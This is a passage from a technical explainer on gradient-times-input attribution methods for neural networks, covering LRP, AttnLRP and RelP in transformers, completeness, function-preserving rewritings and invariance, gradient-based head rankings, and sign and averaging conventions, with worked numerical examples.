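The table compares the plain scores with scores made complete by halving the gradient of a product or by holding the length or the attention weights constant. The last column gives each unit's true contribution, found by setting only that unit to zero.

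| Operation and output | Unit | Plain score | Complete score | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, 6 | u = 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| | v = 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Normalisation, 0.6 | first entry = 3 | 0.384 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| | second entry = 4 | −0.384 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Attention, 0.731 | attended token = 1 | 0.928 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| | query token = 1 | 0.197 | 0 | 0.231 |

Holding part of the computation constant gives the exact contributions of the first entry and the attended token. But it gives the second entry and the query token scores of zero, because they affect the output only through the part held constant. The plain scores for these two are close to their true contributions.

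### When layer-wise relevance propagation is gradient × input

The complete scores in the table follow rules from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that reduces to gradient × input in ReLU networks. If neuron j has sum zⱼ and relevance Rⱼ, its share of the output, then LRP's basic rule gives unit i in the layer before it a relevance of

Rᵢ = sum over j of (aᵢ · wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

When Rⱼ is neuron j's activation times its gradient and the ReLU is active, the activation cancels zⱼ, leaving unit i's gradient-times-activation score. When the ReLU is inactive, its relevance and slope are both zero.

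Any bias inside zⱼ receives a share of the relevance, so the sum of the LRP scores differs from the output by the same amount as the sum of the gradient × input scores. A common variant adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by values near zero, which makes the equivalence approximate. Other variants favour positive contributions over negative ones and give different scores.

For nonlinear functions other than ReLU, LRP usually passes a neuron's relevance through the function unchanged. *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?*, a documentation page for the LXT software library, shows that this amounts to replacing the function's slope with its output divided by its input. For example, SiLU multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. At −2, it returns −0.238 and has a slope of −0.091. Multiplying the slope by −2 gives a score of 0.182, which has the wrong sign.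 Dividing the output by the input gives 0.119, and multiplying that by −2 gives back −0.238. Geometrically, LRP replaces the tangent at the current point with a straight line from that point to the origin, so the score gives the exact effect on the function's output of setting its input to zero.

Deep Taylor Decomposition, the theory often cited in support of LRP, doesn't settle which LRP rule to use. It applies a Taylor approximation to each layer's relevance around a reference point that the user chooses. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove that if the reference points don't move when the layers' inputs change slightly, the result is the gradient times the difference between the input and its reference point. With a reference of zero, this is gradient × input. If the reference points move with the inputs, the user can justify any explanation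 by choosing how they move.

The approximation is also valid only if the reference point lies in the region where the network computes the same linear function as at the input. Sixt and Landgraf tested several common rules on a small untrained network, and every rule produced some reference points outside this region.

### Modified backward passes for transformers

Ali and colleagues adapted LRP to transformers by treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominators as constants. In code, this means detaching those quantities, so the software doesn't compute gradients through them, and then running ordinary gradient × input. Detaching doesn't change the network's output, and it leaves less to compute in the backward pass. In tests that added or removed parts of the input in order of their scores, this method did better than existing ones on most of the text, image and molecule tasks.

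Its weakness, shown in the table, is that the query token gets no credit for directing attention. A later method, AttnLRP, lets relevance flow into the attention weights. It splits the relevance of each product equally between the two factors and uses plain gradient × input for the softmax. In the example with one-number embeddings, the attended token gets 0.415 and the query token gets 0.049. These sum to only 0.464 because gradient × input isn't complete for a softmax. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) defend this shortfall in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* by comparing it to the share that a bias receives, since a softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero.

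Arras and colleagues prove that LRP and AttnLRP can be computed as gradient × input with a modified backward pass. For AttnLRP, computing the scores this way was 1.5 to 2 times faster than using software that calculates the relevances explicitly. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same approach to find which past values influence a transformer's time series forecasts.

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. Each sentence has at least one noun of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb. They attributed the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, counting only sentences where the model chose the right verb. "Gradient size" is the sum of the absolute or squared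 entries of each token's gradient.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Gradient size | 77.5% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

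Plain gradient × input did very poorly, and on GPT-2 Small it was slightly worse than random scores. The two modified versions, AttnLRP and LRP, did far better. AttnLRP was best on the Llama models and LRP on the GPT-2 models, and Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why.

The test assumes that a model relies on the subject when it chooses the right verb. This is plausible because the other nouns point to the wrong verb, but the model could use other clues. Scores that match a person's idea of the right evidence therefore don't prove that they describe the model, just as with heat maps that overlap an object.

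RelP can be tested more directly because it estimates activation patching. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) derived RelP's modified gradient from LRP. The table lists the main changes to the backward pass.

| Part of the transformer | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the denominator constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| GELU or SiLU | Replace the slope with output divided by input |
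| Product of two activations | Halve the gradient |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect-object identification, using eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. They tested attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. RelP agreed better with exact patching across the models, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

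The value of 0.006 is an extreme case. A few units with large effects can dominate a correlation, so this value doesn't mean that attribution patching was equally wrong about every unit. The comparison also covers only one task. In a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits of SAE latents that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those from integrated gradients, with less computation. Arora and colleagues later found that RelP gave the smallest neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which is further evidence that it works beyond the original task.

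The normalisation example suggests one reason RelP does well on large units. Replacing the whole vector (3, 4) with (0, 5), which has the same length, lowers the output by 0.6. Holding the length constant predicts this exactly, while the plain gradient predicts a fall of only 0.48. But if only the second entry changes, from 4 to 5, the output falls by 0.086. The plain gradient predicts a fall of 0.096, and holding the length constant predicts no change. RelP's advantage may therefore be smaller for units that affect the output mainly through normalisation or attention weights.

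### Whether completeness is evidence that a score is right

A complete set of scores can divide the output in the wrong proportions. With two inputs, the first can have any score as long as the second makes up the difference. Srinivas and Fleuret give a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1.5, 1.5) its output is 6. Gradient × input gives 4.5 and 1.5, while integrated gradients from zero gives 2.5 and 3.5. Both pairs sum to 6, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders. Removing either input alone lowers the output to 0, so each has a true contribution of 6.

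When units interact, completeness can conflict with accuracy. The contributions measured by ablation sum to 12 in the product example, where the output is 6, and to 0.2 in the normalisation example, where the output is 0.6. A method that enforces completeness therefore gets at least one contribution wrong in each example. This is acceptable for dividing an output into shares, but not for predicting what ablation would do.

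Some methods pass on the full relevance at every layer, yet their results don't depend on much of the network. Sixt and Landgraf cite earlier work in which certain LRP rules produced the same heat map after the researchers randomised the weights of the last layer. The rules used only positive coefficients, and multiplying these across many layers gave nearly the same pattern whichever class was being explained.

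The results for transformers don't show that completeness caused the improvement either. AttnLRP loses relevance at every softmax, yet it beat LRP on BERT and Llama. On BERT-base it only tied with gradient size, whose scores don't sum to the output. RelP's scores don't have to sum to the difference between two prompts, because its coefficients come from only one of them. A simpler explanation is that the modified passes use coefficients that remain accurate over larger changes than the gradient does.

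The sum is more useful as a check on the calculation. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero and checking that the LRP scores for the input tokens add up to the logit, which can reveal a mistake in the code. For AttnLRP, the check also has to allow for the relevance lost at each softmax. Individual scores can still be wrong when the total is right. The small network's input scores sum exactly to its output, although the score for x1 differs from its true contribution by 3.

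## Which rewritings of a network leave the scores unchanged

Many different sets of weights give a network the same output on every input. In the small network, for example, we can multiply both weights into h1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

- h1 = ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2)
- y = 0.2·h1 − h2 + 4·h3

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so the smaller outgoing weight cancels the larger incoming ones. On the input x1 = 2, x2 = 1, the activation of h1 rises from 3 to 30 and its gradient falls from 2 to 0.2. As a result, h1 now ranks first by activation and last by gradient size. Its gradient-times-activation score is still 6, since 3 · 2 = 30 · 0.2.

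A function-preserving rewriting changes a network's weights or internal coordinates but not its output on any input. According to *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), a quantity that changes under such a rewriting is a property of the particular weights rather than of the function they compute. Only some of these rewritings leave gradient-times-activation scores unchanged.

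### The total and the individual scores

Let a be the vector of activations in one layer, g the gradient with respect to it, and F the function that the rest of the network applies to a to produce the target. Suppose a rewriting replaces a with a′ = T·a, where T is a fixed matrix, and changes the later weights to compensate. If F′ is the new function from the layer to the target, then

F(a) = F′(T·a) for every a

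By the chain rule, g = Tᵀ·g′, where g′ is the new gradient and Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. Therefore

a · g = a · (Tᵀ·g′) = (T·a) · g′ = a′ · g′

The layer's total score never changes. When T has an inverse, the new gradient is g′ = (T⁻¹)ᵀ·g, which cancels the effect of T on the activations when the scores are summed. The total is the rate at which the target changes as the whole activation vector is scaled up, and that rate doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe the vector.

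The score of a single unit i becomes

(sum over j of Tᵢⱼ · aⱼ) · (sum over k of (T⁻¹)ₖᵢ · gₖ)

In general, the new score mixes one unit's activation with another unit's gradient. The mixing disappears if every row and column of T has only one nonzero entry. If that entry is c, the new activation is c·aⱼ, the new gradient is gⱼ/c, and the score is still aⱼ·gⱼ. Such a matrix can rescale units, flip their signs or reorder them. Any other T changes some unit's score for at least some activations and gradients.

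Rotation is an example. Turning the vector (h1, h2) clockwise by 45° gives two new units:

- u1 = (h1 + h2)/√2
- u2 = (h2 − h1)/√2

On the same input, u1 is 4.24 and u2 is 0. Their gradients are 0.71 and −2.12, so the scores change from (6, −3) to (3, 0), and the total is still 3. In both pairs, each score correctly gives the effect of removing its own unit, because y is linear in all four units. The scores differ because removing u1 is a different intervention from removing h1.

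With a nonzero baseline b, the same results hold for a − b if b also becomes T·b. This happens when the baseline is a mean or comes from another prompt, because the researcher measures it in the rewritten network. A fixed baseline, such as 1 for every neuron, would break the invariance.

### What each architecture allows

We can describe the activations after the ReLUs in rotated coordinates. But u1 and u2 are not ReLU neurons, and we can't generally turn them into neurons by rotating the sums inside the ReLUs. On the second input, x1 = 1, x2 = 2, the sums for h1 and h2 are 3 and 0. Rotating them gives 2.12 and −2.12, and the ReLU sets the negative one to zero, so the network would output 5.5 instead of 10.

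*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which linear changes to the input of common nonlinear functions produce a linear change in the output. These are reordering and positive scaling for ReLU, and only reordering for the sigmoid. Without a nonlinear function, any invertible matrix works. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) adds sign flips for tanh, since negating its input negates its output.

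*Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) states a general result for essentially every activation function in common use. A linear change before the function is equivalent to a linear change after it only if the first change just reorders the units and multiplies each by a number. Each neuron therefore keeps its score under every rewriting of this type.

| Part of the network | Linear rewriting that preserves the output | What keeps its own score |
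|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | Reorder, or multiply by a positive number | Each neuron |
| tanh neurons | Reorder, or flip the sign | Each neuron |
| Sigmoid, GELU or SiLU neurons | Reorder | Each neuron |
| Gated MLP neurons | Reorder, or scale the ungated branch | Each neuron, after gating |
| A head's queries and keys | Mix the entries of each vector | The whole query or key vector |
| A head's values | Mix the entries of each vector | The whole value vector and the head's output |
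| Residual stream | Rotate | The whole stream and each component's output |

The rows on attention follow from how a head uses its vectors. A match score is the inner product of a query and a key, so multiplying all the queries by c and all the keys by 1/c leaves every match score unchanged. More generally, the queries can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the keys are multiplied by its inverse transpose. The values can also be multiplied by an invertible matrix if the matrix that writes them to the residual stream is changed to cancel it. The attribution score of a single entry of a query or value vector can therefore differ between networks that compute the same function.

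*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) describes how newer architectures restrict these changes. Rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on token position, rule out most mixing but still allow scaling. If several heads share one set of keys, their queries must all scale by the same factor. In SwiGLU, a common gated MLP, each neuron multiplies an ungated "up" value by a gate. Scaling the up value's weights by c and the neuron's outgoing weights by 1/c preserves the output. Kim uses only positive factors, but negative ones also preserve the output, so the sign of the neuron's activation is arbitrary. A negative factor flips the sign of both the activation and its gradient, which leaves the score unchanged.

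Every component reads from and writes to the residual stream through a weight matrix, so a program can rotate the stream by applying the rotation to the weights that write to it and the inverse to the weights that read from it. Normalisation allows only changes that preserve a vector's length, and the program must first fold the normalisation layer's learned scaling, and any subtraction of the mean, into neighbouring weights. Kim cites a compression method that rotates a transformer's internal representation before deleting rows and columns. The rotation would change scores for single entries of the stream but not scores for whole heads.

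This is one reason to score the neurons inside an MLP layer, as Arora and colleagues did, instead of the entries of its output vector, which are residual-stream coordinates.

Godfrey and colleagues also found experimental support for treating neurons as special. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotating the units of a layer reduced the share that responded to a recognisable concept, but it didn't in a version without a nonlinear function at that point.

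Weight sharing restricts the choice of factors further. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, and Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* that each hidden unit must therefore use the same scaling factor at every step. A channel in an image classifier likewise needs one factor for all positions. The scores still stay the same under these rescalings, because each unit's factor cancels.

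### Splitting and flipping neurons

Some rewritings change the number of neurons. For example, we can replace h1 with two copies, each with the original incoming weights and an outgoing weight of 1. Each copy has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 1, so it scores 3. Their scores still total 6, because the proof for the total doesn't require T to be square. But h1 ranked first by magnitude, whereas each copy only ties with h2. Three equal copies would score 2 each and rank below h2.

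The copies don't need equal outgoing weights. Weights of 5 and −3 also add up to the original 2, and they give scores of 15 and −9. Splitting a neuron can therefore give one copy any score, as long as the two scores add up to the original score. Exact ablation has the same problem, since removing the first copy lowers the output by 15.

Another exception keeps the number of neurons the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* describes rewritings that act on a group of neurons together, which are possible because ReLU is the sum of an even function and a linear one: ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. Negating z leaves the first part unchanged and reverses the second. If the linear parts of a group of neurons add up to zero, we can therefore negate all their incoming weights without changing the output. For example, these two expressions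 are equal for every input:

- ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2)
- ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(−x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2)

At x1 = 2, x2 = 1, the neurons in the first network score 2, 1 and 0, and those in the second score 0, 0 and 3. The new activations are not a fixed linear function of the old ones, so the earlier result about individual neurons doesn't apply. This rewriting needs an exact cancellation that is unlikely to arise by chance in a trained network, but the example shows that even two ReLU networks of the same size can compute the same function with different neurons.

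### Rescaling and flipping a learned feature

SAE latents can also be rescaled. Doubling a latent's direction d and halving its value z preserves the latent score, z · (g · d), but quadruples the projection score, (a · d) · (g · d).

The table shows this for latent B from the earlier example, which has z = 3.75, a · d = 4.2 and g · d = 0.4.

| Change to latent B | z · (g · d) | (a · d) · (g · d) |
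|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.68 |
| Double d and halve z | 1.5 | 6.72 |
| Flip d and z | 1.5 | 1.68 |
| Flip d only | −1.5 | 1.68 |

Latent A's projection score was 6, so doubling the length of B's direction would move B from below A to above it.

The projection score stays the same when d becomes −d, because both of its factors change sign. This suits a direction whose sign is arbitrary, such as the main axis of variation in a set of activations. In most SAEs, however, the latent values can't be negative, so z can't be flipped along with d. Flipping d alone gives a different latent, which subtracts what the original added, so the sign of its score should change.

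The formulas also respond differently when the coordinates of the activation vector change. Suppose a becomes T·a, every latent's direction d becomes T·d, and the encoder changes to give the same latent values. Then g · d and the latent score stay the same for any invertible T. In the projection score, a · d becomes (T·a) · (T·d), which equals the original only if T preserves lengths and angles. Rotating the residual stream therefore leaves both formulas unchanged, but stretching the coordinates changes the projection score. The difference arises because erasing the component along d depends on which directions are perpendicular to d, while setting a latent to zero does not.

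### Moving the zero point

A linear rewriting keeps zero at zero. Adding a constant moves it, and gradient × input depends on where it is.

Suppose we record the small network's second input as x2′ = x2 − 1. To preserve the function, we add biases to the hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2′ + 1)
- h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2′ − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x2′ − x1 + 1)

The original input x2 = 1 is now x2′ = 0. The gradient is still 3, but gradient × input falls from 3 to 0. The missing 3 is now attributed to the new biases, which score 2 in h1, 1 in h2 and 0 in h3. If the baseline also moves, from 0 to −1, the score is (0 − (−1)) · 3 = 3 again, because shifting a value and its baseline by the same constant leaves their difference unchanged.

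In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used handwritten-digit classifiers to demonstrate the problem. They built two networks with the same weights. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took values from −1 to 0 and had adjusted biases in its first layer. The networks had the same outputs and gradients, but their gradient × input maps differed. Integrated gradients also gave different maps when the baseline was an all-zero image. The maps matched when the baseline was filled with the darkest pixel value in each data set, because that baseline shifted by the same amount as the inputs.

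That choice doesn't work in general. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant shade, integrated gradients with the black baseline also changed, because a uniformly black image in the new encoding no longer represented the same original image. They added a drawing of a cat in the same way to impose a chosen pattern on the map for a particular digit.

Kindermans and colleagues treat such changes as failures of the methods. For gradient × input, the main problem seems to be the unstated baseline. In the second network, zero represents a white pen stroke instead of the black background, so the score estimates the effect of changing a pixel to white instead of black. If the baseline is specified as an actual image and encoded the same way as the input, both networks give the same scores, even with the checkerboard or the cat.

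Hidden units can have the same problem. Ollivier (2015), in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, points out that changing a network from sigmoid to tanh neurons only requires dividing the connection weights by 4 and shifting the biases. The sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1 and tanh's between −1 and 1, so 0 is at the bottom of the sigmoid's range but in the middle of tanh's. A sigmoid neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 2 scores 1. Its tanh version has an activation of 0 and a gradient of 1, so it scores 0.

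Rewriting a network can move a neuron's zero point even if the neuron remains a sigmoid. The sigmoid of −z equals 1 minus the sigmoid of z, so negating a neuron's incoming weights and bias turns an activation of 0.9 into 0.1. If its outgoing weights also change sign and the next layer's biases absorb the constant, the output stays the same. With a gradient of 2, the original neuron scores 0.9 · 2 = 1.8, but the rewritten one scores 0.1 · (−2) = −0.2. Using the neuron's activation on another prompt as the baseline removes this difference. If that activation is 0.4, the original score is (0.9 − 0.4) · 2 = 1. In the rewritten network, the baseline becomes 0.6 and the score is (0.1 − 0.6) · (−2), which is also 1. Attribution patching and mean baselines are therefore safer than a zero baseline for hidden units whose zero has no special meaning, unlike ReLU neurons, for which zero means off.

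### Three ways to compute the same score

For a ReLU neuron, the scaling symmetry implies that the weights contain the same score as the activation. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, score each weight by multiplying it by the derivative of the target with respect to it. They prove that the scores of a neuron's incoming weights, including its bias, add up to the same total as the scores of its outgoing weights. For h1, the calculation is:

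| Quantity | Value · gradient | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 1 · 4 + 1 · 2 | 6 |
| Outgoing weight | 2 · 3 | 6 |
| Activation | 3 · 2 | 6 |

The incoming weights' scores of 4 and 2 are the same as the earlier edge scores from x1 and x2 to h1.

The proof takes two short steps. Let neuron j have sum zⱼ and activation aⱼ, and let wᵢⱼ be the weight that carries aⱼ into the sum zᵢ. The derivative of the target y with respect to wᵢⱼ is aⱼ · ∂y/∂zᵢ, so the outgoing weights' scores add up to

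aⱼ · (sum over i of wᵢⱼ · ∂y/∂zᵢ) = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

The derivative with respect to each incoming weight is ∂y/∂zⱼ times the activation that the weight multiplies. Multiplying each derivative by its weight and adding the results gives zⱼ · ∂y/∂zⱼ. For an active ReLU, zⱼ equals aⱼ and the slope is 1, so the incoming and outgoing totals are equal. For an inactive ReLU, both totals are zero.

We can also derive the equality from the rewriting at the start of this section. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves y unchanged for every positive c, so the derivative of y with respect to c is zero. At c = 1, this derivative is the incoming total minus the outgoing total.

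The outgoing total equals the activation's score for any nonlinear function, but the incoming total may not if the neuron lacks this symmetry. In the earlier SiLU example, the activation and the product of the input and the slope had opposite signs, so the two totals do too.

Batch normalisation changes the law in another way. During training, it divides each neuron's sum by a measure of how much that sum varies over a batch of examples. Scaling only the neuron's incoming weights then doesn't change the output, so Tanaka and colleagues find that the scores of those weights add up to zero.

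The law also implies that in a ReLU network without biases, the weight scores in every layer add up to the same total, so a layer's average score is inversely proportional to its number of weights. Tanaka and colleagues use this to explain why gradient-based pruning can delete the entire largest layer while other layers still have weights that could be removed, which makes the network impossible to train. They avoid this by using only positive scores and recomputing them after each round of removals.

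The exact relationship doesn't hold for absolute values. In the small network, the absolute values of the hidden scores add up to 9, while those of the input scores add up to 3. Tanaka and colleagues nevertheless observed a similar pattern for a pruning method that uses absolute values, so the number of units in a layer can still influence a ranking across the whole network.

### Rankings that use only the gradient

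Rescaling distorts a ranking based on gradient size alone much more. In the original network, the gradients with respect to h1's weights are 4, 2 and 3, with a combined length of 5.4. For h2 they are −2, −1 and 3, with a length of 3.7. Rescaling h2 by 10, as we did for h1, multiplies the gradient of its outgoing weight by 10 and raises the length to about 30. Now h2 ranks first, though the network computes the same function and h2's gradient-times-activation score is still −3.

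Kim tested how often this happens in trained transformers. Each test compared a model with a rescaled copy that made the same predictions. Kim rescaled either the queries and keys or the values and output weights, using a different factor for each head, then ranked the heads in both versions by the size of the gradients with respect to their weights.

In 66 audits of attention layers in text classifiers, the median top-3 overlap was 1/3, meaning that rescaling typically replaced two of the three highest-ranked heads. Kim also proves that suitable factors can produce any ranking if the heads can be scaled independently and their gradients aren't zero. Scaling a pair of weight matrices by c and 1/c shrinks one gradient and enlarges the other, so an extreme factor can raise a head's score without limit.

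Among 14 audits that ranked heads across a whole model, the largest practical effect came from ELECTRA, a language model, on sentence sentiment classification. Pruning the 22 lowest-ranked heads left an accuracy of 50.92% with the ranking from the original weights and 94.84% with the ranking from the rescaled copy, although the two lists of pruned heads differed in only four heads. The rescaling was arbitrary and happened to help in this case.

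The chosen factors were often larger than the imbalances between paired weights in trained models. In eight public models, Kim needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance these weights. Mild rescaling still caused accuracy gaps of about 18 percentage points on two tasks, but less than one point on the sentiment task. Larger factors may also arise in practice, because some model-compression methods rescale weights before a researcher computes gradients.

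These results concern the sizes of weight gradients. Kim distinguishes these sizes from the scores of Michel and colleagues and Molchanov and colleagues, and notes that multiplying activations by gradients cancels this kind of scaling. The low overlap is therefore not evidence against gradient-times-activation scores.

Kim offers several remedies:

- Measure the effect of ablating each head. This doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled, but takes a separate run for each head.
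- Multiply the size of each weight matrix by the size of its gradient. The scaling factors cancel, as they do in gradient times activation.
- Rescale each pair of matrices to equal size before computing the gradients. All the equivalent versions then give the same ranking.

With each remedy, the top-3 overlap was 1 in all 66 audits. But multiplying sizes can give a different result from adding the products of matching entries, because positive and negative products no longer cancel. For h2's incoming weights, multiplying sizes gives 5, while the entrywise products add up to −3. For adapters made from the product of two small matrices, where mixing as well as scaling preserves the function, Kim derives a separate score from the gradient with respect to the product.

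Rankings that use only activations can also change when neurons are rescaled. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) tested a pruning method that keeps the neurons whose activations vary most across examples. After the neurons of a ReLU network were rescaled by factors between 0.01 and 100, the overlap between the sets kept before and after (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.35, compared with about 0.33 for random choice. Multiplying each neuron's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights raised the overlap to 1.

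For a neuron that affects the outputs linearly, this corrected score equals the squared gradient-times-activation score with a mean baseline, averaged over inputs and summed over outputs. In the small network, the mean-baseline scores for h2 and h3 were −1.5 and −2. Their squares, 2.25 and 4, equal each neuron's variance over the two inputs times its squared outgoing weight. The variances alone, 2.25 and 0.25, would rank the neurons in the opposite order.

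### Can hidden units satisfy implementation invariance?

Sundararajan and colleagues propose implementation invariance as a requirement for input scores. If two networks give the same output on every input, an attribution method should give their inputs the same scores, even if the networks have different architectures. Gradient × input meets this requirement because the derivative of a function doesn't depend on how a network computes the function. Integrated gradients meets it for the same reason, provided the same baseline is used for both networks.

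Methods that modify the backward pass can fail. Consider the rule from RelP that halves the gradient wherever two computed quantities multiply. At x1 = 2, x2 = 3, the function x1²·x2 equals 12, and a network could calculate it in either of two ways:

| Calculation | Halved score of x1 | Halved score of x2 | Plain score of x1 | Plain score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 · x1) · x2 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 12 |
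| x1 · (x1 · x2) | 9 | 3 | 24 | 12 |

The halved scores are complete in both cases but depend on where the brackets are. This dependence is a disadvantage for describing the function. It matters less for predicting the results of patching in a particular model, which RelP has often done better than the plain gradient.

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) strengthens the result for gradient × input in ReLU networks. Two networks need only agree in a small region around an input to have the same input scores and the same total for their biases at that input. The exception is an input that puts a ReLU exactly at zero, where the gradient may depend on the implementation. For example, 1 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) equals x everywhere, but software that sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0 gives a gradient of 0 instead of 1 at x = 1.

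Scores for hidden units can't satisfy the same requirement, because equivalent networks may not have corresponding units. A network with h1 and an equivalent network with two copies of h1 have no common list of neurons to score. We can ask only that scores stay the same when a rewriting preserves the identity of each unit. Kim takes this approach, comparing measurements only after correcting for known changes in labels and coordinates.

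It is reasonable to require that scaling leave the scores unchanged. Multiplying h1 by 10 is like recording a length in millimetres instead of centimetres, and setting h1 to zero lowers the output by 6 either way. An unchanged score would be misleading after splitting, because removing one of two equal copies lowers the output by 3, and a score that estimates the effect of removal should also be 3. A researcher who wants to ignore the split can add the copies' scores.

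The scores' dependence on internal structure is a problem only for claims about the function the network computes, regardless of how it computes it. Researchers who look for a circuit usually want to know how a particular network produces its output, and another network with the same output may compute it differently. They need to say which units they scored, because the result depends on the choice of neurons, directions or latents.

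### Why an invariant score can still be wrong

Every ReLU network that computes the same function as the small one gives x1 a score of 0 on this input, even though setting x1 to zero raises the output by 3. Rewriting the network without changing its function therefore leaves the score's error unchanged too. Passing a test of invariance does not show that a method's scores are accurate, because a method that gave every unit a score of zero would also pass.

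Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because failure shows that the score depends on something other than the effect of removing the unit, while a score that passes may still be an inaccurate estimate. Kim makes this point about the remedies for gradient rankings. After balancing, the same heads are removed from every version of a model, but removing them can still harm its accuracy.

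Armenta also found that invariant features were less useful than non-invariant ones for detecting adversarial examples in a small image classifier. One set of detectors used gradient × input for every class, together with the total for the biases. The other used the activations of the network's last hidden layer, which change under rescaling. The hidden activations gave better results with five of the six types of detector and on all 16 attacks. The detectors were trained on one fixed network, so their features did not have to stay the same when the network was rewritten.

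Asiaee compared pruning methods on an image transformer, training each pruned model further before measuring its accuracy. All the methods, including random pruning, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62%. The extra training had recovered most of the lost accuracy, so this comparison couldn't show whether using the invariant score led to a better choice of neurons.

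## Choice of output, signs and averaging

Two researchers can correctly score the same network on the same prompts and still get different rankings if they choose different targets or sign conventions, or combine their scores in a different order. Some of these choices can't affect a ranking by magnitude, but others can change which unit comes first.

### Conventions that reverse every sign

When a language model predicts one token, the training loss is minus the log-probability of the correct token. Switching the target from log-probability to loss therefore reverses the sign of every score without changing its magnitude. Reporting the effect of removing a unit, (b − a) · g, instead of its contribution, (a − b) · g, does the same.

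Attributions keep their original signs if they measure how removing a unit changes the loss, rather than how the unit contributes to the log-probability. If a unit contributes 2 to the log-probability, removing it raises the loss by 2. Mozer and Smolensky's relevance follows this convention.

These reversals reverse the order of a ranking by signed score but don't change a ranking by magnitude. If a paper lists the ten highest-scoring heads without stating its sign convention, a reader can't tell whether those heads produce the behaviour or suppress it.

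Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts (the original and altered prompts of attribution patching) can change the size of a score as well as its sign, because it turns a − b into b − a and also takes the gradient from the other run. Suppose y = a², with a = 3 on one prompt and a = 1 on the other. The score is (3 − 1) · 6 = 12 in one direction and (1 − 3) · 2 = −4 in the other, while the true contributions are 8 and −8.

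In a network with several units, even the true contributions may not reverse, because the other units also have different values in the two runs. The table shows this for the small network's inputs, (2, 1) and (1, 2). At the second input, the sum inside h2 is zero, and the gradients follow the usual software convention that a ReLU has slope 0 at zero.

| Unit | Score in the run on (2, 1) | True contribution | Score in the run on (1, 2) | True contribution |
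|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| x2 | −3 | −3 | 6 | 7 |
| h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| h3 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |

The hidden scores do reverse exactly, because y is linear in the hidden units. The input scores change in size as well as sign.

### Increasing transformations of the target

Let T be the target and φ an increasing function with a positive slope, φ′. If the target becomes φ(T), the chain rule gives

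new score = (a − b) · φ′(T) · ∂T/∂a = φ′(T) · old score

On a given input, T has a single value, so φ′(T) is the same positive number for every unit. It scales all the scores equally, which preserves their signs and their ranking, whether by signed value or by magnitude.

Replacing the output with an increasing function of it multiplies all of an input's scores by the function's slope at that output. This factor usually differs between inputs, so it acts as a weight when the researcher averages scores across them. For example, probability is an increasing function of log-probability with slope p, so each probability score is p times the log-probability score. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, averaging the probability scores gives the first prompt's log-probability scores 90 times the weight of the second's.

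| Unit and target | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, log-probability | 1 | 5 | 3 |
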